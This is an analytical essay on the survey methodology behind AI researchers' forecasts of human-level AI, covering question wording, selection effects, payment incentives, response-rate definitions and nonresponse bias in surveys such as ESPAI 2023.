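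This result gives only limited support to the view that the groups would agree about HLMI, because two groups could hold quite different views on the pace of AI and still give nearly the same growth forecast. Economists in the study expected growth of only 3.5% even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Several of the same researchers also worked on LEAP, so the two studies are not fully independent.

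Groups that agree about AI progress can still disagree about its danger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with, according to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Grace and colleagues cite its median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general specialists in existential risk. The highest estimate is more than twelve times the lowest, so the reported figure would depend largely on which group was asked.

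### Removing the effects of wording and year

Most published comparisons set one survey against another, so the wording, the year and the group all change together. ESPAI 2023 shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The organisers assigned the two forms at random, and everyone answered in the same month.

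The year of the survey also matters. ESPAI's 50% date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so the forecasts of a group surveyed in 2022 and another surveyed in 2023 could differ widely even if the two groups would have agreed if surveyed in the same year.

| What differs | Comparison | Gap in the 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Grace and colleagues, 2023: NeurIPS and ICML against four added venues | 3 months |
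| Specialism | Walsh: AI researchers against roboticists | 4 years |
| Specialism | Müller and Bostrom: AGI attendees against the most cited authors | 10 years |
| Forecasting record | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: experts against superforecasters | 3 years |
| Form of the question | Grace and colleagues, 2023: fixed probabilities against fixed years | 17 years |
| Year of the survey | Grace and colleagues: 2022 against 2023 | 13 years |

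Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2031 in 2025, 16 years earlier than ESPAI's forecast of 2047. About half of that gap comes from comparing different years, because the Metaculus median was 2039 in 2023, the year of the ESPAI survey. Some of the remaining eight years may come from differences in how general AI is defined.

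The LEAP forecast needs a similar adjustment. Its median of 2050 is close to ESPAI's 2047, but it is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The LEAP question is also easier than ESPAI's in that it covers only non-physical work, but harder in that more than half of the panel must agree that AGI has arrived, which might take years. The two dates therefore don't reliably show whether LEAP's experts are more or less cautious than conference authors.

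In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND. They conclude that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement between forecasts, but that people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different views from the same data.

A large gap remains even when the definition is nearly the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes people who made scored predictions about AI in 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the ESPAI date, on a definition worded almost exactly like ESPAI's. If conference authors had moved their forecasts eight years earlier after 2023, as Metaculus users did, the gap would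 still be about nine years. These forecasters chose to predict AI progress, much as AGI attendees chose to attend a conference about AGI.

### Do optimists become AGI specialists?

The specialists' earlier dates have two common explanations. Sceptics say that the people who go to work on AGI are those who already expected it soon. The specialists can reply that they have studied the question more closely than other AI researchers, most of whom work on narrower problems and seldom need to think about AGI.

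Selection into a profession can make its members' forecasts very different from those of the group they came from, without anyone being dishonest or learning anything. Imagine 1,000 doctoral students, of whom 200 expect human-level AI within 30 years. Suppose 10% of these 200 and 2% of the other 800 go into AGI research. Of the 36 new specialists, 20 (56%) expect human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 20% of all 1,000 students.

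A perfect survey of those 36 people would still report 56%. The figure correctly describes what AGI specialists think, so this is not nonresponse bias. But their agreement is weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because some of it only reflects who chose to work on AGI. The same objection applies more weakly to AI researchers in general, because someone who thought AI would never amount to much would probably have studied something else.

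Some of Müller and Bostrom's results favour selection over expertise as the explanation for the AGI attendees' earlier dates. They describe the attendees as people committed to the view that the field should return to the goal of general intelligence, so a shared belief helped bring the group together. The most cited authors presumably knew at least as much about the technical state of AI, yet they gave later dates and were far less confident about superintelligence. If general expertise in AI led people to expect HLMI sooner, ESPAI 2023 should have shown some sign of it. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecast in that survey, though the groups were small.

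The specialists could answer that citations measure the wrong kind of knowledge, since a researcher can be a leading authority on computer vision and have thought little about when machines will do every job. This is a fair objection, and a reason to judge the groups by their predictions instead of their credentials.

So far, people who expected faster progress have made more accurate short-term forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that in the 2022 tournament a small sample of experts expected more AI progress than the superforecasters did, and that both groups still significantly underestimated what AI could do by 2025. LEAP's experts have made similar errors. In 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more. OpenAI's agents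 resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, more than four years before the deadline. In a later round, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published that forecast, an OpenAI model had scored 33% on one version of the set.

A good record during a period of rapid progress doesn't show that optimistic forecasters had better reasons, because someone who expected fast progress out of temperament alone would have scored just as well. To show that they know more, AGI specialists would have to be better than other researchers at telling which advances will come early and which will come late, including some that will come later than most people think. None of the surveys that compare the two groups has tested this.

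LEAP provides another partial test of whether people choose their employer according to how soon they expect powerful AI. If they do, AI company staff should forecast faster progress than economists, and Murphy and colleagues found no clear sign of that. This is some evidence against strong selection into AI companies in general, but little evidence about AGI specialists or staff at the leading laboratories, which employed only a quarter of LEAP's industry group.

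Selection probably explains a good part of the AGI specialists' earlier dates. The best reason to think so is that they also differed from the most cited authors on a range of other beliefs, including beliefs about brain emulation and superintelligence. Greater knowledge may well explain some of the rest, and so may the influence of colleagues after a person joins the field.

Surveys of people who are already specialists can't separate these causes, because they record opinions only after people have chosen their careers. An organiser could instead ask several thousand new doctoral students when they expect HLMI, then check five years later who had gone into AGI research. If the future specialists had already given earlier dates than the other students, the cause would be selection. If they had started with the same views as the others and moved to earlier dates only after joining the field,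 the cause would be something they learned there or opinions they absorbed. Comparing their later predictions with events would help to show which of these two it was.

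## Getting more people to answer without revealing the topic

A good survey invitation raises the response rate and keeps people's opinions about AI from affecting who answers, but these aims can conflict. An email asking "Will machines outthink us by 2040?" might get many replies, but mostly from researchers who already find the question interesting. A blander email avoids that problem, but more people may delete it.

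### Why people agree to take part

*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) gives an influential account of how people decide whether to answer a survey. According to the theory, each feature of a request, such as its topic, sponsor, payment or length, can make a person more or less likely to answer, and the size of the effect varies from person to person. Someone who distrusts the sponsor, for example, is less likely to answer. A feature also matters more when the request makes it prominent, so a topic that the email barely mentions should have little effect.

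Suppose one researcher loves arguing about the future of AI, and another finds such talk tedious but would happily answer a 15-minute survey for $50. An unpaid survey that advertises its topic will get a reply only from the first. If the organiser plays down the topic and offers the money, both have a reason to reply. Similarly, *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* proposes that people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs.

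*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* uses leverage-salience theory to predict that people interested in a survey's topic should agree to take part more readily than others, and that payment should narrow this gap. If payment doesn't narrow the gap, it can raise the response rate without improving the sample.

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 researchers, 200 are keen on the future of AI and would on average give HLMI a 60% chance by some fixed year. The other 800 would give it 40%, so the average for the whole list is 44%. The table shows two ways payment could double the response rate.

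| | Keen researchers who answer | Others who answer | Response rate | Respondents' average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 10% | 52% | 8 points |
| Payment adds 10 points to each group's rate | 80 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 20% | 48% | 4 points |
| Payment doubles each group's rate | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 20% | 52% | 8 points |

The bias halves if payment adds the same number of percentage points to each group's response rate, because most of the extra replies come from people with little interest in the topic. It doesn't change if payment doubles both rates.

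### How the 2023 survey approached people

ESPAI 2023 began with an advance email announcing the survey and inviting questions. The organisers discussed concerns with the researchers who wrote back. The invitation followed five or six days later, with a private link and a promise of anonymity. Most people on the list received it on October 15 and then got four reminders, the last on October 23, a day before the survey closed. The two pilot groups started four days earlier and received five reminders.

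Reminders mainly help with people who meant to answer but forgot or were busy that day. There is no obvious reason why these people would expect HLMI unusually early or late. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the response rate was 8–9% before reminders and about 17% after several, though some of the late replies would presumably have come in anyway. Reminders are much less likely to persuade someone who has read the invitation and decided that the survey is a bad idea.

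The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress". The 2022 questionnaire had opened similarly: AI Impacts told respondents that it was "conducting a study of progress in artificial intelligence" and asked for their best guesses. Neither description mentioned danger or human extinction, although both surveys asked about them.

This wording hides the questions about risk much better than it hides the questions about timing. Asking when HLMI will arrive is asking about the future of AI progress, so a researcher with strong views on that subject could recognise the topic at once. A vaguer phrase, such as "a survey of researchers in your field", would conceal more but would give people less reason to open the email.

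Respondents could take $50 or give the same amount to charity. The organisers estimated that the median person would need 16 minutes, so the payment works out at nearly $190 an hour. If all 2,778 respondents had claimed it, the total would have been about $139,000. The payment company did not allow some people to receive the money, and Grace and colleagues warned in the invitation that only the donation would be available in some countries. The offer was probably less attractive there, which could matter for the forecast because researchers' forecast dates for HLMI vary with where they studied.

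Payment also affects who answers. Fifty dollars means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer. A commenter on the post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that payment reduces how much people's views affect whether they answer, but makes academics and junior staff more likely to reply. This seems a worthwhile tradeoff for forecasting the HLMI date, because seniority made no clear difference to that forecast.

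Response rates can be low even when a study offers payment and disguises its topic. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, offered to pay authors from NeurIPS and ICML for interviews about their views on AI and the future of the field. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, although one of its sample questions asked about the "benefits and risks of AI". Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of these authors replied, and that the method favoured friendly, sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the money. An interview takes more effort than a short questionnaire, so the low rate is not very surprising.

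### The payment test

The organisers first offered the $50 to only one of the two random pilot groups of 1,003 addresses. The pilot ran for four days, with one reminder. Grace and colleagues report that the response rate was "substantially higher" in the paid group. The organisers then extended the offer to everybody, including the group that had started without it.

Neither their paper nor AI Impacts' page on the 2023 survey gives the two response rates, so readers cannot tell whether payment added four percentage points or fifteen. The design was sound, though. If addresses failed as often as in the whole list, each group had about 920 that worked. With roughly 10% of them answering, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than three points, so payment very likely did raise the early response.

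The payment's effect on the final response rate is less clear. Some of the people who answered quickly for $50 might have answered for nothing after the third reminder, so part of the payment's effect may have been to get replies sooner. The organisers could have tested this by leaving the unpaid group unpaid until the survey closed. Instead, they offered everyone the money, which is understandable if they wanted as many replies as possible, but it ended the comparison.

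The pilot was also far too small to show whether payment changed the forecast. If 10% of each group answered, and the usual share of them gave a usable HLMI forecast, each group would have produced fewer than 60 forecasts. If those forecasts had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for the difference between the two averages would be about ±11 points.

### Trials adjusted along the way

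Other evidence, however, suggests that payment may not raise the response rate. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic proposed writing to a random 4,000 researchers and offering each $100. Even if 30% replied, the payments would total $120,000, less than the maximum the 2023 survey could have paid. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, answered that the team had tried $100 "last year" and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Grace apparently meant the 2022 round, and gave no figures. The critic found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant.

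A bigger payment could put people off. A stranger's email promising $100 for a few minutes' work looks a little like a scam, and some researchers may feel that so much money comes with an obligation. But Grace's remark is difficult to weigh without knowing how many people received the offer, or whether it was compared with a smaller payment or with none.

In AI Impacts' 2022 trials of logos and affiliations, Grace sent invitations under various combinations of four names, or under no name. The names were the University of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute (then an Oxford research centre) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit known for its warnings about AI. Response rates before reminders were 8–9% for every combination of logos. They varied more with the stated affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well,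 and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace put this down to chance.

Grace also says that this "was not a careful scientific experiment". The aim was to get more replies, so Grace sent invitations in tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation along the way, and concentrated on whatever seemed to be working, all of which makes the results harder to interpret.

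Tiny batches give erratic response rates. If the true rate is 8.5% and a batch contains 50 people, the organiser should expect about four replies, but anything from one to eight (2% to 16%) would be unremarkable. If a new logo goes out with a new subject line, nobody can tell which of them made the difference. Timing also varies between batches, and one that arrives just before a conference deadline may do worse than one sent a week later, whatever logo it carries.

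Dropping the variants that do badly causes a subtler error, because an abandoned variant tends to look worse than it is. Suppose $50 and $100 work equally well, but the first batch offered $100 has a low response rate by chance. If the organiser then abandons $100, that low figure stands, whereas later batches would have brought the average back up. If the team tried out $100 as informally as the logos, this alone could explain the disappointing result.

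Another reason not to rely on the similar response rates for different logos is that two versions of an email can attract the same number of replies from different kinds of people. If 1,000 invitations under each of two logos bring in 85 replies each, the response rates are identical, even if 30 of the 85 replies under one logo come from people worried about AI and only 15 do under the other. The organiser would have to compare the answers to detect this difference.

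The 2023 pilot deserves more weight than the earlier trials because it randomly assigned who was offered money and invited both groups on the same day. Its results support paying $50 rather than nothing, but it is still unclear whether $100 or $500 would work better.

### What recipients could still find out

Some researchers could work out the topic despite the vague description. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 emails linked to earlier rounds of ESPAI and named some of the organisers, along with their affiliations with Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn. Anyone who followed a link could learn what the survey was likely to ask, and many people on the list already knew because they had taken part before.

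The survey had also become well known. By May 2023, AI Impacts' list of places that had cited the 2022 round included five pieces from *The New York Times* and others from *The Economist*, *Bloomberg*, *Vox* and *Politico*. One headline was "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". A researcher who remembered coverage like this would associate the survey more with the dangers of AI than with forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. The effect on the HLMI forecast would depend on whether people who worry about AI also expect HLMI sooner.

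AI Impacts doubts that recognition matters much. In the 2024 round, only four respondents mentioned Grace's first name in their written comments, and two of them said they knew of Grace. This is a minimum, since most people who recognise an organiser have no reason to write it down. Asking every respondent at the end of the survey whether they had already heard of it would give a much better figure and let the organisers compare the forecasts of those who had and those who hadn't.

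AI Impacts also argues that the linked pages do not emphasize extinction, and that the page on the 2022 survey takes a while to reach it. This is only partly convincing. The page begins with background and methods, but the second point in its summary of results is that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. A reader who skipped to the results would see this within seconds.

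Recipients could also learn the topic by opening the questionnaire. They could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, about 3% of nonrespondents with working addresses. Even if the questions drove all of them away, they are too few to change the average for the whole list much. The larger uncertainty is about people who recognised the survey from the email and never opened it.

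### A better test

As a stronger check, AI Impacts itself suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Before sending anything, the organiser would fix the size of the higher-paid group, keep to it, and draw that group at random from the list. Its members would be offered perhaps $200, and everyone else the usual $50. Apart from the amount offered, both groups would get the same email and reminders on the same days. The organiser would then compare the groups' forecasts as well as their response rates.

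Suppose that $50 brings in 15% of people, who on average give HLMI a 50% chance by some fixed year, while $200 brings in 40%, who average 46%. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $200, the better-paid group consists of those same willing people (15% of the list) plus others who needed the extra money (25%). Write *x* for the average forecast of the people who needed the extra money. Then

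**0.15 × 50 + 0.25 × *x* = 0.40 × 46**

which gives an *x* of about 44%. If the 60% who refused even $200 think like the people who needed the extra money, the average for the whole list is about 45%, and the ordinary survey was about 5 points too high.

The calculation assumes that people who would answer for $50 would also answer for $200, but some may find the larger sum suspicious. It also assumes that people who refuse $200 are like everybody else, but they may differ, for example because they object to the survey on principle. The test can't confirm either assumption. Still, the organiser would have forecasts from the quarter of the list who wouldn't answer an ordinary survey, and a much better basis for guessing about the rest.

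The cost depends on how small a difference the organiser wants to detect, so an organiser with a modest budget could rule out a large bias but not a small one. Suppose the main survey supplies 1,714 HLMI forecasts, as in 2023, and everyone in the better-paid group gets the HLMI question. For an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the groups, the organiser would need about 600 forecasts at $200 each, or $120,000. Detecting an 8-point difference would take only about 120 forecasts, which at a 40% response rate means writing to 300 people and paying $24,000.

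The organisers could test the invitation's wording with almost no extra work. They could send a random half of the list the usual description and tell the other half plainly that the survey asks when machines will outperform people at every task. If the two groups' forecasts matched, the organisers could stop worrying about what the email reveals. If the group told the topic forecast earlier dates, the organisers would have good reason to remove the links to past surveys and to send the next invitation from a university that few people associate with the subject.

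## Working out the response rate

A response rate is the number of respondents divided by the number of people contacted, and an organiser has some choice in how to count both. AI Impacts gives the rate for ESPAI 2023 as 15%. It could also have honestly reported 12%, or nearly 18% if it counted everyone who opened the questionnaire as a respondent.

### One survey, several rates

The table uses the counts that Grace and colleagues published for 2023.

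| Who counts as responding | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,270 who opened the survey | 18,459 working addresses | 17.7% |
| 2,778 who answered at least one question | 18,459 working addresses | 15.0% |
| 2,650 who finished | 18,459 working addresses | 14.4% |
| 2,778 who answered at least one question | 20,066 addresses found | 13.8% |
| 2,650 who finished | 20,066 addresses found | 13.2% |
| 2,778 who answered at least one question | about 21,800 names | 12.7% |

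The published response rate of 15.0% excludes addresses that bounced or failed, which makes sense for judging how well the invitation worked. But if the survey is meant to describe all authors at the six venues, 12.7% is the better measure because it is the share of the whole list that responded.

Survey researchers have agreed on definitions of response rates partly to stop organisers from choosing whichever rate looks best. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) credits the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) with most of this progress. AAPOR began publishing its *Standard Definitions* in the late 1990s.

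AAPOR defines six response rates. Rates 1, 3 and 5 count only complete questionnaires, while Rates 2, 4 and 6 add partial ones. The rates also differ in how they treat cases that may not be eligible for the survey, such as an unanswered telephone number that may not belong to a household. Rates 1 and 2 keep all such cases in the denominator, Rates 3 and 4 keep the share estimated to be eligible, and Rates 5 and 6 drop them.

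An author list has little of this uncertainty, because anyone can check that a person published at one of the venues. A strict organiser would therefore keep the failed addresses in the denominator. ESPAI 2023 then has a response rate of 13.2% counting only finished questionnaires (Rate 1), or 13.8% counting partial ones as well (Rate 2). The published figure is closest to Rate 6.

AAPOR also expects organisers to state how much of a questionnaire a person must fill in before it counts as partial. ESPAI required one answer, but many surveys would count someone who answered only one question as a nonrespondent. The choice hardly matters for the 2023 survey, in which only 128 of the 2,778 respondents stopped before the end, but it matters a good deal for some other surveys.

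### Other surveys on the same basis

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers whether machines could come to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. They ran the survey in May 2024 and invited a random selection of authors who had published in 2022 at the six venues ESPAI 2023 used. The shared venues make the survey a useful comparison with ESPAI 2023, although its subject is different.

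Each response rate in the next table is the number of people who answered at least one question divided by the number contacted, excluding failed addresses where the organisers reported them. The last column gives a stricter rate where one is available.

| Survey | Answered | Contacted | Response rate | Stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 1,634 | 21.5% | |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 2,652 | 19.8% | 11.2% gave usable forecasts |
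| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | about 4,271 | 17.3% | 12.5% finished |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 18,459 | 15.0% | 14.4% finished |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 582 | 9,407 | 6.2% | 5.3% finished |
| NLP Metasurvey, 2022 | 327 | 6,323 (the whole target population) | 5.2% | |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | about 4,250 | roughly 100,000 (implied) | about 4% | |

By the usual measure, ESPAI's response rate was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2022. The rate for finished questionnaires alone was higher in 2023, because 95% of respondents finished that year, compared with 73% (536 of 738) in 2022. It isn't clear why so many more respondents dropped out in 2022.

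The 2019 survey lost the most respondents between a first answer and a usable forecast. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions, and another 14 gave unusable answers. Some of the 214 may never have seen the questions, because a technical error left out part of the questionnaire for some people. The organisers sent a corrected version the following March.

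That survey also has two published response rates. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 20%, while Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give 17%, from 524 respondents out of 3,030. The 3,030 seems to include people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, whom the organisers also contacted. There were 2,652 new authors and 352 earlier respondents, which makes 3,004, close to 3,030. But *Forecasting AI Progress* reports 84 replies from the earlier respondents in addition to the 524. If that is right, the combined rate was 608 out of 3,004, or 20%, and the 17% is too low.

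The paper on ESPAI 2016 contains a similar discrepancy. Grace and colleagues calculated the response rate from 352 respondents but used 406 when they compared respondents with nonrespondents. Counting all 406 would raise the rate from 21.5% to 25%.

The number of people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted is only an estimate, worked out from a 4% response rate. AI Impacts says the team also excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires. If the 4% counts only the questionnaires the team kept, about 5% of the people invited completed one.

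The most surprising contrast in the table is between ESPAI 2023 and the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Both surveys invited authors from the same venues and year, paid $50 and revealed little about the topic in the invitation. Yet ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, while the later survey, a little over six months after ESPAI closed, had a rate of 6%. Several differences may have contributed. The later questionnaire took a median of 30 minutes, about twice as long as ESPAI's organisers had estimated for theirs, so it paid about half as much per hour. The addresses had also had longer to go out of date, and 11% of them failed, compared with 8% for ESPAI. Many of the people invited had presumably received an ESPAI invitation and several reminders the previous October. Because the rates differed so much between two surveys of nearly the same pool of people, neither rate measures how willing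 AI researchers are to answer surveys in general.

ESPAI itself may have had a similar drop in 2024. AI Impacts puts the number of researchers in that round at 1,580, but it still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025 and had no post about them on its blog in January 2026. It mentions in passing that "tens of thousands" of people could have explained why they declined the 2024 survey. If it wrote to 20,000 people and 1,580 is the full count of respondents, the response rate was about 8%. This is a rough estimate, since a firm figure would require the number of working addresses.

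### Few answers do not mean many refusals

Many ESPAI results rest on only a few hundred answers, usually because the organisers showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. A small number of answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most respondents refused to answer.

In 2023, for example, the survey asked each respondent for forecasts on only four of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, so an average task would have gone to about 285 people (2,778 × 4 ÷ 39). Each task received around 250 usable forecasts, which is about 88% of the people asked about it and 9% of all respondents.

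The questions about human extinction have caused the same confusion. Only 655 people in 2023 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, within the next 100 years, because the organisers wrote three versions of the question and gave each person one. Another 1,321 people answered a version with no time limit, and 661 answered one about humans failing to control AI. In total, 2,637 people, or 95% of respondents, answered one of the three.

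Item nonresponse therefore needs its own denominator, the number of people who saw the question. In 2023, 90.3% of the people who saw the most-skipped question answered it. That question was about when AI could do the job of an AI researcher, in the form that gave fixed probabilities. Everyone who saw the question about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity answered it, but Grace and colleagues think this was probably because nobody could continue without answering, so anyone who objected to the question had to leave the survey.

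A small count in the 2022 survey is harder to interpret because more people dropped out. Everyone was supposed to be asked whether HLMI would be good or bad, but only 559 of the 738 respondents (76%) answered. Random assignment can't explain that shortfall, and most of the missing people had probably quit the survey before they reached the question.

Organisers also lose answers when they clean the data. For the 2023 questions about timing, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers in which the probability that an event had already happened fell as the years went by, which is impossible. They also removed 568 incomplete answers and some smaller groups. In total, they removed about 1,360 of 17,793 answers, just under 8%.

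Combining these losses gives a response rate for the HLMI forecast itself. The organisers appear to have randomly assigned every respondent to either the HLMI question or the one on full automation of labour. They obtained 1,714 usable forecasts from the first group and 774 from the second. The total of 2,488 is 90% of respondents and 13.5% of working addresses. The 13.5% figure is probably the fairest rate to quote beside the 2047 forecast, because it allows for random assignment but still counts people who skipped the question, dropped out or gave an impossible answer as nonrespondents. The equivalent figure for the 2019 survey is 11%. ESPAI 2023 therefore got usable forecasts from a larger share of the people it contacted, even though its published response rate was five points lower.

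### Is 15% normal?

AI Impacts calls the 2023 ESPAI's 15% response rate "broadly typical or high" for this sort of survey. Its main evidence is a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26%. But Hamilton also found that surveys with longer invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hamilton's analysis was a white paper of industry guidance, published on the website of SuperSurvey, a survey company. ELMO Software's *Tips On How To Increase Your Survey Response Rates* gives figures that appear to come from the same analysis: 199 online surveys in the US, with a median response rate of 26.45% and 523,790 invitations in total, an average of about 2,600 per survey. With that total, at most 26 surveys could have had more than 20,000 invitations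 each, and the real number was probably much smaller. The 10% figure must therefore depend on a few very large surveys or on a trend extended from smaller ones.

The surveys were also at least twenty years old by the time of ESPAI 2023, and nothing in ELMO Software's summary suggests that many were of scientists. Grace and colleagues argue separately that low response rates are common among specialists such as scientists, but their only support is Bray and von Storch's report on a survey of climate scientists.

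Comparing ESPAI's response rate with those of postal or telephone surveys would be unfair to ESPAI, because web surveys usually get fewer replies. *Web Versus Other Survey Modes* (Daikeler, Bošnjak and Lozar Manfreda, 2020) updates a 2008 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others). The 2008 study pooled 45 experimental comparisons and found that response rates were 11 percentage points lower on the web than by other methods.

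The best available benchmark for ESPAI's response rate is other surveys of AI researchers. Small surveys of selected groups have had much higher response rates than ESPAI. Etzioni heard from 41% of the AAAI Fellows he polled, and Müller and Bostrom heard from about 31% of their four groups, many of whose members knew them. Surveys sent to large numbers of authors have had lower rates, and among those in the table that contacted more than 5,000 people, ESPAI 2023 had by far the highest.

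A 15% response rate is good for a mass email to AI researchers, as AI Impacts says, but it doesn't show that the respondents are representative. If enthusiasts are more likely than others to answer every survey about the future of AI, a survey with a typical response rate will overrepresent them, as other such surveys do.

### How well response rates predict bias

*Improving response rates and evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* (Phillips, Reddy and Durning, 2016), a guide for medical educators, recommends dealing with both response rates and nonresponse bias. Low response rates don't reliably mean large bias, so an organiser can't rely on raising the rate alone to deal with bias.

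Researchers have checked how closely response rates are related to nonresponse bias by collecting studies that measured the bias. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) analysed 59 such studies in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*. *Against All Odds*, a later paper on survey methods, summarises their result and that of an earlier meta-analysis by Groves as showing that the amount of nonresponse was not a good indicator of the average level of bias. But it also cites Cornesse and Bosnjak's (2018) newer meta-analysis of 69 papers, which found that surveys with higher response rates tended to have less bias.

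The two conclusions are easier to reconcile with another version of the bias formula, in which each person has some chance of responding:

**nonresponse bias = covariance of opinion and chance of responding ÷ average chance of responding**

The covariance measures the extent to which people with higher forecasts are more likely to respond. If it is zero, there is no bias at any response rate. Otherwise, a higher response rate reduces the bias only if the covariance doesn't grow by at least the same proportion.

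The earlier example of payment, with its 200 keen researchers and 800 others, shows both possibilities. Without payment, the covariance is 0.8 and the average chance of responding is 0.1, so the bias is 8 points. The payment that doubles everyone's chance of responding raises the average to 0.2 but also doubles the covariance to 1.6, so the bias stays the same. The payment that adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance also raises the average to 0.2 but leaves the covariance at 0.8, so the bias halves to 4 points.

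If the extra replies in real surveys usually come from a mixture of these two patterns, higher response rates would go with less bias on average, but the rate of any one survey would be a poor guide to its bias. Bias can also vary between questions in the same survey, because each question has its own covariance. At the same 15% response rate, ESPAI 2023 could have almost no bias on when a robot will fold laundry and a large bias on whether AI will be dangerous.

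Response rates are especially unhelpful for ranking surveys of AI researchers, because nearly all the large surveys have low ones. The share of people who didn't respond, one of the two terms in the original formula, was 78.5% in ESPAI 2016 and about 96% in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. If respondents' average probability of HLMI by some year were 10 points above nonrespondents' in both surveys, the bias would be about 8 points in ESPAI 2016 and 9.6 in the other survey. If the difference were 13 points in ESPAI 2016 and still 10 in the other survey, ESPAI 2016 would be more biased, despite a response rate five times as high.

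## Comparing those who answered with those who did not

Organisers who invite people from a list of authors know the name of everyone who didn't answer, so they can look up public facts such as how long each person has worked in the field and who employs them. If nonrespondents differ from respondents on these facts, their forecasts may differ too. ESPAI 2016, the 2019 survey and ESPAI 2023 all made this comparison, and the results broadly reassured the organisers of all three.

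### How the comparison works

The organiser first draws a random sample of nonrespondents, because looking up all of them would take too long. ESPAI 2023 had about 15,700 nonrespondents with working addresses. At ten minutes each, looking them up would take about 2,600 hours. A sample of 400 would take under 70 hours and would give the share of women or company staff among nonrespondents to within about 5 percentage points.

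An assistant then searches for each person online. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to record each person's citations, gender, region of first degree and years since starting a doctorate. They used the same public sources for respondents. Gathering the facts differently for each group could create a false difference between those who answered and those who did not.

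The organiser also has to know which invited people answered. Sending each person a separate link makes this possible, but the organiser must then keep names apart from the published answers.

### The 2016 comparison

The table gives the main results for 2016. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the two groups were alike.

| | Respondents (406) | Nonrespondents (399) | p-value |
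|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

A few highly cited researchers can raise an average citation count, so Grace and colleagues also compared the logarithms of the counts, which reduces the influence of those researchers. By this measure, a typical respondent had about 365 citations and a typical nonrespondent about 600. Respondents had roughly 40% fewer citations by both measures.

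Gaps in the public record may explain a little of the difference in career length. The assistant could not find the region of first degree for 12.5% of nonrespondents, compared with 8.4% of respondents. If people who are hard to find online are mostly newcomers, leaving them out makes nonrespondents look more senior than they are. But even if an extra 4% of nonrespondents had no experience, the average career length for all nonrespondents would fall only from 11.1 years to 10.7.

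The 2016 team reported that 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some people counted in both, but it did not compare respondents' employers with those of nonrespondents.

### The 2019 comparison

The 2019 team looked up all 524 respondents and a random sample of 446 nonrespondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports 19 comparisons between the two groups, including those in the table. With that many, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so the team applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

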